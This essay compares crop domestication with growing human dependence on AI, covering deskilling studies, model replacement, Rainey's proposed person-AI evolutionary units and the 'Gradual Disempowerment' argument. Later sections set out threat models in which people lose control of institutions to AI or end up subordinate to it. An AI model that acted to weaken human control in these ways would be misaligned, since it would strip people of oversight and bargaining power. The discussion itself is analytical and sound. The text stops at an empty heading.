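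Michael Pollan popularized the plants' side of domestication in *The Botany of Desire* (2001). He was planting potatoes near an apple tree full of bees when it occurred to him that a bee, if it could think about this, would probably believe, wrongly, that it was exploiting the blossom. Gardeners may be making the same mistake about potatoes. Although he did not think grasses have plans, Pollan also suggested that agriculture could be seen as something the grasses did to people to defeat the trees, since farmers cleared forests to sow grain.

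In *Sapiens*, published in English in 2014, the historian Yuval Noah Harari popularized the idea that wheat domesticated people, not the other way round. He called the Agricultural Revolution "history's biggest fraud". He argued that people who had lived varied lives as foragers now spent their days clearing stones, weeding and carrying water, and ate worse as a result, while the extra food supported larger populations and pampered elites.

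Rindos's account requires only that people and their crops evolved together. Harari's version also requires that early farmers lived worse than foragers and that their descendants could not return to foraging. Either of these two claims could be false even if Rindos was right.

### Did the first farmers mean to do it?

The eighteenth-century naturalist Georges-Louis Buffon called bread grain "not a gift of Nature but the great, useful fruit of [man's] researches". A few specialists still hold a version of this view. In *Plant domestication in the Neolithic Near East*, Abbo and Gopher (2020) reject the claim that domesticated plants arose through mutualism. They argue that the peculiarities of the region's first crops point to conscious domestication by people who knew their plants well and had begun to see their relationship to the world differently.

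The best evidence that early farmers chose plants deliberately comes from pulses. Most wild lentil seeds stay dormant after sowing, and only about one in ten sprouts in the first season, so a farmer could easily harvest fewer lentils than he had sown. On this argument, lentil farming must have become worthwhile only after people had noticed and chosen the rare plants whose seeds sprout readily.

The ears of wild wheat shatter when ripe and scatter their grain, while those of domesticated wheat hold together until someone threshes them. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies (1990) calculated that, with the right harvesting methods, non-shattering plants could have taken over a wheat field within two centuries, and perhaps within a few decades. Archaeologists have found a much slower change. Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox reported in *How Fast Was Wild Wheat Domesticated?* (2006) that non-shattering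 wheat emerged about 9,500 years ago and that shattering forms were still common in fields 2,000 years later. *Human-Plant Coevolution* (Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues, 2022) summarises evidence that people may have cultivated wild plants for thousands of years before non-shattering wheat emerged.

The selection must have been weak. For non-shattering plants to go from 1 per cent of a field to 99 per cent, the ratio of non-shattering to shattering plants must rise by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. If this takes 2,000 harvests, each non-shattering plant needs to leave only about 0.5 per cent more descendants per harvest than a shattering one. If it takes 200, each needs to leave about 4.7 per cent more. A farmer who deliberately sowed only grain from unbroken ears could have made the same change within a few years.

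Abbo and his colleagues reply that domestication itself may have been quick, and that archaeologists are seeing the later, slower evolution and spread of crops that people already had. Wild cereals growing as weeds among the crop, or gathered from nearby hillsides, would also make the change look slower than it was. This is possible, but it doesn't explain why people who knew which wheat they wanted tolerated so much of the other kind for 2,000 years. The slow change in the archaeological record is good evidence that wheat growers did not consistently select for ears that held together. It is much weaker evidence about lentils, and it doesn't show that wheat growers were unaware of what they were doing in other respects. Like the man who bred from his best pointers, they could have chosen their seed carefully without planning a new kind of plant.

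People can become dependent on a crop they chose deliberately, so the dispute matters less for dependence than it may seem. Iowa's farmers switched to hybrid maize deliberately and still ended up unable to save their own seed. Even if Abbo and Gopher are right that the first farmers were breeders in the full sense, those farmers could not have known how many of their descendants would need the crop.

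### Longer hours and shorter bodies

Work by the economist Samuel Bowles could support Harari's claim that early farmers lived worse. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers*, Bowles (2011) estimated the calories people obtained per hour of work from foraging and from growing the first cereals. He used archaeological evidence and records of foragers and of farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land. According to a press note from the Santa Fe Institute (2011), where Bowles works, foragers obtained about 50 per cent more calories per hour. The Associated Press (2011) reported a slightly larger gap, with farming producing about three-fifths as much food as foraging.

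These estimates rely on people who lived thousands of years after the first farmers, often in very different places. But other evidence also makes it unlikely that farming saved work. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* found that people in traditional farming societies use more energy each day than foragers do, and suggests that early farmers may have accepted extra work in return for a more predictable food supply. That exchange would have been sensible for people who feared food shortages more than extra work, and it is harder to call a fraud.

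Skeletons provide more direct evidence of how people fared, because children who are often hungry or ill tend to grow into shorter adults. But height also depends on genes, and the people who brought farming to Europe differed genetically from the foragers already there. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that genes for tallness became much less common in Europe when farming arrived. Early farmers could therefore have been shorter than foragers without being less healthy.

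Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to remove this effect by comparing the measured heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with heights estimated from their DNA. Relative to these estimates, early farmers were about 1.5 inches (3.8 cm) shorter than the foragers before them, according to Archaeology's *Europe's First Farmers May Have Been Shorter Than Expected* (2022). By the Iron Age, people had regained 3.27 cm of this shortfall.

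The result is less secure than it sounds. When the team also allowed for differences in ancestry across the whole genome, the gap fell to 2.82 cm (P = 0.12). If farmers and foragers did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12 per cent of the time, which is too often for most scientists to rule chance out.

Most other studies also found that farmers' growth suffered. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and found impaired growth followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, which reviews studies from many regions, reports that most found a decline in height, but a few found none or even a small short-term increase. It attributes the decline to famine, a narrower diet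 and the infections that spread in permanent settlements.

Early farmers' poor health does not prove that farming was an inferior way to get food, because, as Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011), they may have been unhealthy from living close to one another and to their animals. He bases his case against farming's productivity on calories per hour rather than skeletal evidence. But Harari's claim is about how people lived, so it doesn't matter to that claim whether poor diet or crowding stunted a child.

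### Why farmers did not go back

If farming meant more work and worse health, people should have given it up. Some may have done so early on, while there was still enough wild food for everyone. Population growth gradually removed that option.

The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel found that the proportion of young people among skeletons in cemeteries increased abruptly in many parts of the world when farming arrived. This shows that births rose, because when more children are born, young people make up more of the population and therefore more of the dead. In 2011 he estimated that women in farming communities had about two more births each than women in foraging communities. More children also died, so the population grew much more slowly than the extra births suggest. Jabran Zahid, Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly found in 2016 that the forager population in what are now Wyoming and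 Colorado had grown by about 0.04 per cent a year over thousands of years, the same long-run rate as prehistoric farmers in Europe. Farming may therefore have mattered mainly because it let populations keep growing beyond the point where foragers would have run out of food.

Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 500 farmers. A population growing by 0.04 per cent a year takes about 5,800 years to go from 50 to 500, and adds only 1 per cent in a 25-year generation, so no generation would notice that it was giving anything up. Once 500 people live there, the valley's wild food can feed only a tenth of them. Harari gives the example of a village that grew from 100 people to 110 because of ploughing. If the villagers had wanted their old life back, he asks, which ten would have volunteered to starve?

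Bowles's figures are compatible with this because they measure food per hour of work, while the number of people a valley can feed depends on food per hectare. Farming can produce less food per hour than gathering and still produce far more per hectare. In the full valley, one family might still live well by gathering in the remaining woods while everyone else farms, but all 500 people could not live by gathering. Cochrane's treadmill is the reverse, because a farmer who refuses alone loses money, but all farmers could refuse together without ruin.

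Foraging also becomes less rewarding as people farm more, and Angourakis and colleagues suggest several reasons. Families that spend their time teaching children to farm may lose their knowledge of wild foods within a generation. People who stay near their fields soon deplete the surrounding land, and expanding fields take up more of it. The busiest weeks of farming may also coincide with the best time to hunt or gather. The valley's 500 farmers might therefore no longer be able to feed even 50 people by foraging.

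Some farmers did partly go back to foraging. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (2012), Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued that people in mainland Britain largely gave up cereals some centuries after adopting them, and relied on livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts. The population seems to have fallen at around the same time. This fits well with the explanation that farmers couldn't go back because they had too many people to feed, since a smaller population could again live without grain.

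Each generation might have thought carefully about whether to plant a little more wheat and been right to do so, and nobody ever had to choose between foraging and thousands of years of farming. Asking whether people keep choosing a crop against their considered interests therefore misses how they came to depend on it.

### A model of people and plants

Angourakis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how people and a plant could come to depend on each other. It divides each population into types numbered from 1 to *n*. Type 1 relies least on the other population, while type *n* relies on it most and usually helps it most. A type-1 person mostly forages and a type-*n* person mostly farms. A type-1 plant grows well in the wild and a type-*n* plant needs a field.

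The number of people, H, changes at each step according to

H(next) = H + *r*H − *r*H²/K

Here *r* is the natural growth rate and K is the carrying capacity, the number of people the available food can support. When H is much smaller than K, the population grows at nearly the rate *r*, and when H equals K it stops growing. The carrying capacity has two parts:

K = F + B

F is the number of people the plant can feed, which equals the number of plants multiplied by the average amount each contributes. B is the number of people all other foods can feed. The same equations apply to the plants, but there F is what people do for them, such as weeding and sowing, and B is what they get without people. The plants have a maximum area to grow in, while people have no fixed limit.

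At each step a small share of each population changes type at random, as happens when genes mutate or people try something new. Then selection acts on the types. The fitness of type *i*, which determines how fast it spreads, is

fitness of type *i* = ((*n* − *i*)B + *i*F)/(B + F)

Suppose there are ten types of people, from type 1, who depend least on the plant, to type 10, who depend on it most. If the plant feeds 40 people and other foods feed 60, type 1 has a fitness of (9 × 60 + 1 × 40)/100 = 5.8 and type 10 has a fitness of (10 × 40)/100 = 4, so foragers become more common. If the plant feeds 150 people and other foods feed 50, type 1 has a fitness of 3 and type 10 has a fitness of 7.5. Once the plant provides more than half the food, selection favours people who depend on it more heavily, and they in turn support more plants.

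In the default run, the populations of people and plants both begin mostly with type 1 and soon level off. For about 200 steps, the environment supports about 100 plants without human help. Meanwhile the mix of types changes, slowly at first and then abruptly, and people shift towards farming before most of the plants have changed. The number of plants then dips because the new types grow poorly in the wild, which supports only 20 of them compared with 100 of type 1. People's efforts so far support about 80 more, which is not yet enough to make up for the loss. As people do more, the plants complete their shift, and both populations rise to a second, higher level.

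The researchers ran the model with 10,000 combinations of settings, and most did not lead to full change in both populations. Plants changed more readily than people did. In some runs people farmed a plant that stayed largely wild, and in others the two populations alternated endlessly between strong and weak dependence. Small changes in a setting could change the result, but the initial number of people or plants hardly mattered.

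One result supports the gloomier half of Harari's story. Both populations could change completely even when a fully domesticated plant fed people only half as well as a wild one (contributing 1.5 instead of 3), because there were enough extra plants to make up the difference.

However, the researchers did not fit the model to any real crop, and part of the result follows directly from the fitness rule, which assumes that people who rely on the plant do better once it provides most of the food. The model shows how that assumption leads to mutual dependence without anyone planning it, but not whether this happened in the Near East. It also doesn't settle the argument with Abbo and Gopher, because the equations would be the same whether people switched types by accident or on purpose.

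### Ants that cannot leave their farms

Leafcutter ants depend on the fungus they farm, and nobody could have intended that dependence. They cut leaves, carry them underground and feed them to the fungus, which is the main food of their young. The fungus grows swollen tips full of nutrients, which the ants harvest. When a young queen leaves to found a colony, she carries a piece of the fungus in a pouch in her mouth, so the crop reproduces along with the farmers.

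Sanne Nygaard and colleagues compared the genomes of seven fungus-farming ants and their crops in *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* (2016). They estimated that ants began farming 55 to 60 million years ago, and found that the ants lost the ability to make arginine early on. Ants need arginine to build proteins, so they then had to get it from food. The fungus probably already supplied enough that a mutation breaking the ants' own arginine production, which would normally be harmful, had no ill effect, and so selection did not remove it. The fungi also lost some of the enzymes that break down plant material.

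The ants lost an ability because they had stopped needing it. No ant preferred farming to its old way of life, and the fungus did nothing to disable its farmers. A farming village can lose its knowledge of wild plants in much the same way, but the village can relearn it if someone nearby still knows it, whereas the ants would need new mutations to restore their lost genes.

### Skills that fade with AI

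People can lose a skill much faster than a species loses a gene. The most widely discussed evidence from AI comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors started using software that highlights possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that doctors did without the software before and after it arrived. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, when they were using the software on other patients, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

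The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result is worrying if the software caused it. But the study did not compare them with doctors who had never used AI. The number of examinations nearly doubled after the software arrived, and busy doctors may miss more. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Some of the fall may therefore have come from the workload or a change in patients, but the study cannot show how much.

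Experiments have since provided firmer evidence about learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Compared with pupils who never had a chatbot, those who could use an ordinary one did 48 per cent better in practice sessions but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with unfamiliar programming tools. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it do the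 work.

The people in these experiments never acquired the skills, rather than losing skills they already had. But a company may eventually lose a skill this way, if junior staff don't learn to do the job without AI and senior staff retire. Some skills are more at risk than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next without the computer.

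An owner of AI who loses skill also becomes less able to judge which configuration to copy. Suppose an insurer compares two configurations on claims that have only two possible decisions. One gets 95 per cent right and the other 90 per cent, and the insurer scores them by how often they agree with its claims handlers. If the handlers are right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the better configuration agrees with them on 86 per cent of claims and the other on 82 per cent. If the handlers' accuracy falls to 70 per cent, the scores become 68 and 66 per cent. The gap is half as large, and the insurer would need more than six times as many test claims to detect it as reliably. It can avoid the problem by testing on old claims whose correct outcome it knows, but somebody skilled had to decide those claims.

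### Depending on wheat and depending on one wheat

Farmers who depend on wheat don't necessarily depend on any particular variety. They have replaced their varieties many times, just as banana exporters replaced Gros Michel with Cavendish when disease made it necessary. A farmer who switches varieties may lose part of a harvest, but a country that stopped using wheat would have to replace a large part of its food.

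The difference is greater for AI because models replace one another so quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model now typically loses its place within weeks. Few owners can have come to depend on a model that has led so briefly. But they keep using AI of some kind, so their staff get less practice at working without it.

Suppose an insurer once employed 60 claims handlers and now has ten, who check what its AI decides. If its supplier withdraws the model, the insurer may need a few weeks to adapt its instructions to another model and test the result. If it had to stop using AI altogether, it would need to find and train 50 people, which could take years. The insurer can therefore refuse any one configuration fairly easily, but refusing all of them would be much harder and is becoming harder still. If it measured only how easily it could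 replace one configuration, it would conclude that it did not depend on AI.

Some owners depend on a particular model. A company may have built so much software around one model's behavior that it cannot easily switch, and some people who protested the loss of GPT-4o did not want any other model. But an old model is easier to bring back than an old crop. Stored seed eventually dies unless someone grows it and collects fresh seed, whereas stored weights last as long as someone keeps intact copies. OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back in August 2025 because it had kept the weights. An owner also needs the instructions, compatible software and suitable hardware, and only the supplier can restore the weights of a closed model.

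Stored weights let an owner restore an old model, but not the staff and skills it has lost. The insurer could restore last year's configuration in an afternoon, but its 50 former handlers have other jobs and some of their skills have faded. To guard against depending on AI in general, it would have to keep people in practice, for instance by having them decide some claims without AI's help. It would then be paying for work that the software could do more cheaply, an expense its rivals might not take on.

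Leafcutter ants have less freedom than the insurer. Nygaard and colleagues concluded that the ants' growing dependence on a single lineage of fungus was probably essential to their large-scale farming, and contrasted this with human agriculture. An owner that can change configurations but cannot do without AI is more like a wheat farmer. The owner can still reject a bad configuration, so it can still breed, but it can no longer reject them all when all the options are poor.

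### Could people and AI become one unit?

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that such dependence could go much further. Several times in the history of life, organisms that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. For example, complex cells, including those of animals and plants, began when one ancient microbe came to live inside another. Rainey proposed that people and their AI devices could form a new unit of this kind.

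His argument depends on the idea that an outside rule can make two partners reproduce together before they have evolved to do so. He illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differ only in whether they glow red or green. An equal mix of the two looks yellow. The researchers put a mixture in each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 mixtures furthest from equal and used each of the others to start two new wells. After 35 rounds they still had yellow mixtures, even though the green strain grew slightly faster. When they picked the 30 survivors at random instead, that advantage let the green strain take over every time.

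For people and AI, the rule would require everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. Families would then differ in their combinations of person and AI, children would inherit both, and some combinations would leave more descendants than others, so the pair would meet Lewontin's conditions. Rainey expects that selection would then make people increasingly dependent on their devices, until the pair stayed together without the rule. He notes that parents already pass on phones full of their own apps and data. He answers the objection that a hammer also passes from parent to child by saying that AI learns from its user and responds at once, so the two can adapt to each other much faster.

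Present AI does not meet these conditions well. Millions of customers use the same few models, so families differ less in their AI than the argument requires. A model that a child received at birth would be obsolete long before the child had children, unless the family had a reason to preserve what the model had learned. There is also no evidence that differences between AI systems affect how many children people have. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Rainey's paper, describes this line of enquiry as more speculative than the issue's other topics.

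Rainey (2026) has since set out the conditions more fully in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, which distinguishes three routes. A widely used AI system might persist and improve without reproducing, and so change which people do well, but this alone would not create a new unit. That would require either AI systems that reproduce as independent lineages and form lasting partnerships with people, or AI that children reliably inherit from their parents. Of these two, only the independent lineages go beyond obedient AI, since people could do all the copying of inherited AI.

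A new unit would not necessarily serve the partner that created it. In the ancestor of complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position. Michael Hochberg, his co-author on a 2025 article, is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier transitions also reduced the partners' autonomy and produced more stable forms of organisation. That may reassure a biologist, but it is less comforting to anyone who values the autonomy.

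Businesses may come closer to meeting the conditions than families do. Rainey points out that companies vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI configuration included all of a company's routines, training and decisions, someone could copy the configuration to a new place and hire new people to work with it. This would create an offspring company that resembled its parent. Companies that produced more offspring would become more common. Rainey expects these companies would then hire, train and keep people according to how well those people followed the AI's routines.

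A restaurant chain can already do part of this without AI when it opens a new branch with a manual and a training course. A configuration could make the copy more exact and include decisions that no manual covers. Suppose the insurer licenses its complete claims operation to 20 new firms, and each recruits handlers who work well with the software. The software is obedient, and the owners can still decide whether to license it again. But handlers who prefer to judge claims for themselves would find fewer jobs, and each new firm would start with no one who had handled a claim without the software.

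## How crops and herds changed laws, states and bodies

Someone who joins one of these new insurers doesn't decide whether it should run on AI. Other people made that decision earlier, and it shapes the firm's training and division of work. The children of early farmers were in a similar position, because they grew up among fields, stores and rules about who could take from them. When organisms change their surroundings and the new surroundings affect which of them do well, biologists call it niche construction. Farmers could keep choosing every seed they sowed while their crops changed the conditions in which they chose.

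### Property

Foragers usually share large finds, such as a big animal or a store of honey, with their group. This custom makes farming unattractive, because someone who spends months clearing and weeding a plot gains little if everyone may take from the harvest. In the twentieth century, neighbours of would-be farmers among the !Kung of Botswana and the Batek of Malaysia claimed shares of their harvests.

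If early farming also produced less food per hour than foraging, it is hard to see why anyone took it up. In *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), Bowles and Choi proposed that farming and private property each made the other possible. In their simulation of forager groups, farming evolved only in groups that recognised private property, according to WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013). Bowles called the idea an informed theory.

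A later paper, Bowles and Choi's *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (2019), builds on a game devised by the biologist John Maynard Smith. In the game, two people meet, and one of them has something valuable. An aggressor always fights for it, and a sharer never fights. A third type, which Maynard Smith called "Bourgeois", fights only to keep what he already has.

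Suppose a harvest is worth 6 and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth 10. Two people who fight are equally likely to win, so each averages (6 − 10)/2 = −2. In a population of Bourgeois types who always agree on who possesses what, each person is the possessor half the time and averages 3. If the non-possessor mistakenly believes the harvest is his in one encounter in ten, and the two fight, the average falls to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−2) = 2.5. A lone sharer would average 1.35 and a lone aggressor 1.6, so neither type spreads. If such mistakes occur in half of all encounters, the Bourgeois average drops to 0.5 while a lone sharer gets 0.75. Sharing can then spread, and respect for property breaks down.

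Mistakes of this kind are likely with wild food, because it's hard to say who possesses an antelope that wanders across the valley. A sown field, a penned goat or a full storeroom is much easier to mark and defend. Farming therefore makes property more stable, which in turn makes farming worth the effort.

One person would struggle to start this process alone. In the simple game, a lone Bourgeois among sharers averages 4.5 to their 3, but Bowles and Choi add punishment by the rest of the group, which anthropologists have observed in small societies. If punishment for refusing to share lowers his payoff by more than 1.5 per encounter, he does better by sharing like everyone else. Claiming property therefore benefits him only once enough people respect the claim. Bowles and Choi think this explains why farming began independently in perhaps a dozen places at most, although tens of thousands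 of groups could have tried it and foragers knew that plants grow from seeds.

In their account, the climate became steadier about 11,700 years ago, and some foragers settled at unusually rich sites, where they could own houses and stored goods before they farmed. A few of these sites also had plants worth cultivating. Farming could then have caught on because it reduced quarrels, even if it didn't produce more food for the same work. So crops extended private property, which already existed, to much more of what people lived on.

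Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015), in *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*, re-examined the 2013 model and agreed that farming need not have been more productive. They also found that small groups that resisted change were more likely to take up farming. The theory is weakest in its evidence about property, because rules of ownership left few traces before writing. Archaeologists have found private storerooms and signs that families or lineages held garden plots, but a family with its own storeroom may still have had to feed its neighbours in a bad year.

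Ownership of crops also did not quickly produce a lasting class of rich people. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, survey evidence from western Eurasia and find that large differences in wealth were rare and short-lived until at least four thousand years after farming began. In the model, the change in property happens because the crop stays in one place and is worth guarding. It doesn't require a small group that profits at everyone else's expense.

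### Grain and the tax collector

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that the earliest states all lived on grain because grain suits tax collectors. It grows above ground in fixed fields, ripens at a predictable time and keeps well in storage. A collector who arrives at harvest can see the crop, measure it and take a share. Scott wrote that history records no states based on cassava, which can stay in the ground until the farmer wants it and rots soon after he digs it up.

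The older explanation, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus supported rulers, soldiers and scribes. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2022) argues that a growing population would have eaten any such surplus, and that taxation created the surplus that supported the state. Suppose 100 farmers grow 100 rations and need one each. A ruler takes 15, and the population shrinks. If 75 farmers can still grow 90 rations, because each now has more land, they can feed themselves and hand over 15 every year.

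Farmers in the model can also choose a crop that is hard to tax. Suppose roots yield 80 and nobody can take any, while grain yields 100 and the ruler takes 30 per cent. A farmer would keep only 70 if he planted grain, so he plants roots. If grain yields 120, he keeps 84 and plants grain. A state can therefore survive only where grain yields more than the hard-to-tax crops even after tax, however fertile the land.

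To test this, Mayshar and colleagues used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 societies, most of them described in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Its scale of political organisation runs from 1, for societies with no authority above the local community, to 5, for large states. Societies whose main crop was a cereal scored 0.70 higher on average than the rest. But rulers may have made their subjects grow cereals, so this difference alone doesn't show that cereals came first.

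The researchers therefore calculated how many more calories the best cereal could yield than the best root crop in each place, given its climate. Rulers can't change the climate, so any effect of this advantage on political organisation presumably comes through the choice of crop. The researchers used the advantage to predict which societies would grow cereals, then compared those predictions with the societies' scores. They estimated that growing cereals raised the score by slightly more than 1 point. One point is the step from a tribe to a small chiefdom, or from a large chiefdom to a state. Once they accounted for cereals, the productivity of the land had no significant effect.

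Mayshar and colleagues found the same pattern when crops crossed the Atlantic after 1492. Maize and potatoes changed how much food each region could grow and how far cereals outperformed roots there. Political hierarchy increased where the advantage of cereals increased, but not where land merely became more productive. They accept that none of their tests is conclusive. Their evidence on taxation comes from only 56 societies, and large granaries might have required leaders even without taxes.

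Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) replicated the paper under the same title, *The Origin of the State*. They reproduced the main results from the original data and code but found them fragile. When they capped the most extreme 3 per cent of values for the cereal advantage, the estimated effect of cereals fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. Controlling for climate type also weakened the effect in several versions of the analysis. Among societies that farmed, those that relied more on agriculture had more complex hierarchies whether they grew cereals or roots. The replication covered only the Ethnographic Atlas results, so its findings do not undermine the tests that use the Atlantic crossing and ancient cities. The journal accepted a comment on the original paper in 2025, according to a Bank of Canada record.

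In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages to estimate which traits came first and to avoid counting related cultures as independent cases. The main crop was grain in 76 states and another crop in 14. Their model suggests that grain usually came before the state. Intensive farming, with irrigation or fertiliser, was at least as likely to be a result of statehood as a cause. But they found no link between grain and states among the 241 cultures in the largest African language family.

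They found that states gave up non-grain crops about nine times as readily as other societies did. This is their most useful finding on who breeds whom, because it suggests that once rulers lived on grain, they or their officials helped decide what farmers grew. Japan's Tokugawa rulers, for example, assessed taxes in rice, which gave villages a reason to grow it even if they preferred to eat something else. Grain's features made it easy to tax, but the pressure on farmers to grow it instead of roots came from people who wanted the revenue.

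In *An Archaeobotanical Perspective on the Relationship between Grain Crops, Non-Grain Crops*, the archaeologist d'Alpoim Guedes (2019) thinks Scott exaggerates the role of grain. Charred grains survive well and are easy to recognise, but mashed and roasted roots leave little behind, so archaeologists underestimate how many roots people ate. Roots can also be stored. The Maya could keep cassava for up to 16 weeks in underground chambers, and people in the Andes freeze-dried potatoes. Grain also did not always lead to subjection. She cites work suggesting that the Ifugao of the Philippines adopted intensive rice farming and that this helped them resist Spanish colonisers.

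Geography may also explain why grain and states occur together. The blog post *The Origins of States* discusses work by Schönholzer and François on places that people could not easily leave, such as a fertile valley surrounded by desert. States emerged in these places, and people there were more likely to build shared food stores. If such places also suited cereals, cereals could correlate with states without causing them.

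Living under a state was not necessarily worse for farmers. Stored grain attracts bandits as well as officials, and in Mayshar and colleagues' model, farmers do better under a ruler who takes a predictable share than under bandits who take what they can. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar called productive root crops "a curse of plenty" because they prevented states and held back economic development, though farmers may have preferred to keep their whole harvest.

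### Milk

Herds changed people's genes as well as their institutions. Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people make much less lactase after early childhood, but about a third of the world's adults keep making it, a trait called lactase persistence. Different mutations produce this trait in Europe, East Africa and Arabia, and all of them spread among people who kept animals for milk. Lactase persistence is one of the clearest cases of a domesticated species changing which people had more descendants.

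Europeans used milk widely from the beginning of farming, but lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk as an adult, remained rare for thousands of years and became common only around 1000 BC. The usual explanation was that the trait spread wherever people used milk because adults who could drink it were better fed. Richard Evershed, Mark Thomas and colleagues tested this in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022). They mapped milk use over about 9,000 years from nearly 7,000 fat residues in pottery from more than 550 sites, and compared it with ancient DNA from over 1,700 people. They found that differences in milk use between places and periods did not help to explain how the trait spread.

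Evidence from living people also casts doubt on the old explanation. In UK Biobank, a large health database, British adults without the trait drink nearly as much milk as those with it and show little sign of harm. In a healthy person, undigested lactose usually causes wind or diarrhoea at worst, but diarrhoea can kill someone already starving or ill. Evershed and colleagues found that signs of famine and of exposure to disease explained the spread of the trait better than milk use did. They suggest that people drank more fresh milk during famines because they had run out of cheese and other fermented products, which contain less lactose.

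The variant could have spread even if it made a difference only occasionally. To rise from 1 per cent to half of a population's copies of the gene, it would have to grow 99-fold relative to the old version. Over 3,600 years, or 144 generations of 25 years, each copy would need to leave about 3 per cent more copies per generation than the old version. If the variant mattered in only one generation in ten, it would need to leave about 38 per cent more in each of those generations. That would be severe selection, but famines or epidemics might cause it.

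Milk's chemistry and people's hardships caused this change, and no group had to profit from it. The trait gave people more choices without trapping them. A Dane who can digest milk can stop drinking it, whereas an ancestor without the trait risked his life by drinking it in a famine. People can also rely on dairy without the trait. Few Mongolian herders have it, yet they get much of their food from fermented dairy products.

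AI has no close counterpart to this genetic change. Current language models have existed for less than one human generation, and nothing suggests that anyone's genes affect how well they do with AI. Institutions can change much faster than genes, so property and taxation offer better comparisons.

### If institutions stop needing people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI ever rebelled. Companies now need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to treat people tolerably well even where voting does little. If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason weakens. Formal controls such as elections might survive, but people would have less power to enforce them.

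Kulveit and colleagues add that the effects can spread from one institution to another. A company that earns most of its money from AI can spend some of it lobbying for laws that favour AI, and those laws let it earn more. People who try to resist through politics may find that the economy has already changed who has political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually be unable to secure even their basic needs, and by then be unable to reverse the change.

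Their argument resembles Scott's because both depend on where a government gets its revenue. Taxes on personal incomes and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, while taxes on company profits supply about a tenth. If AI replaced much paid work, the government would have to collect far more from the owners of AI. Data centres would be easy to tax because they are large, stay in one place and have electricity meters, which makes them more like wheat fields than cassava plots. Their profits would be harder to tax, since a company can report them in another country.

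Oil provides a partial test. Governments funded by oil need less from their citizens, and many political scientists have concluded that this makes democracy less likely. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 after following countries over many decades. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it became rich from oil, and it remained one. If Andersen and Ross are right, the oil mattered less than who received the money and what institutions already existed.

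Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted the paper's conclusion when it came out. He argued that if AI systems faithfully serve their users, people can ask them for advice, learn that they are losing influence and act to protect themselves. This objection is serious for obedient AI, but good advice doesn't give anyone bargaining power. A claims handler may learn from her AI adviser that her job will disappear, but she still can't make the insurer need her. An insurer that keeps employing her out of kindness may lose business to competitors that cut such jobs.

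Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. So a group can keep its influence without supplying labour, at least while the state still needs other workers. Nobody has seen what happens when most citizens are in that position, so the strongest form of Kulveit and colleagues' claim remains untested.

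### Electricity, political money and refusals

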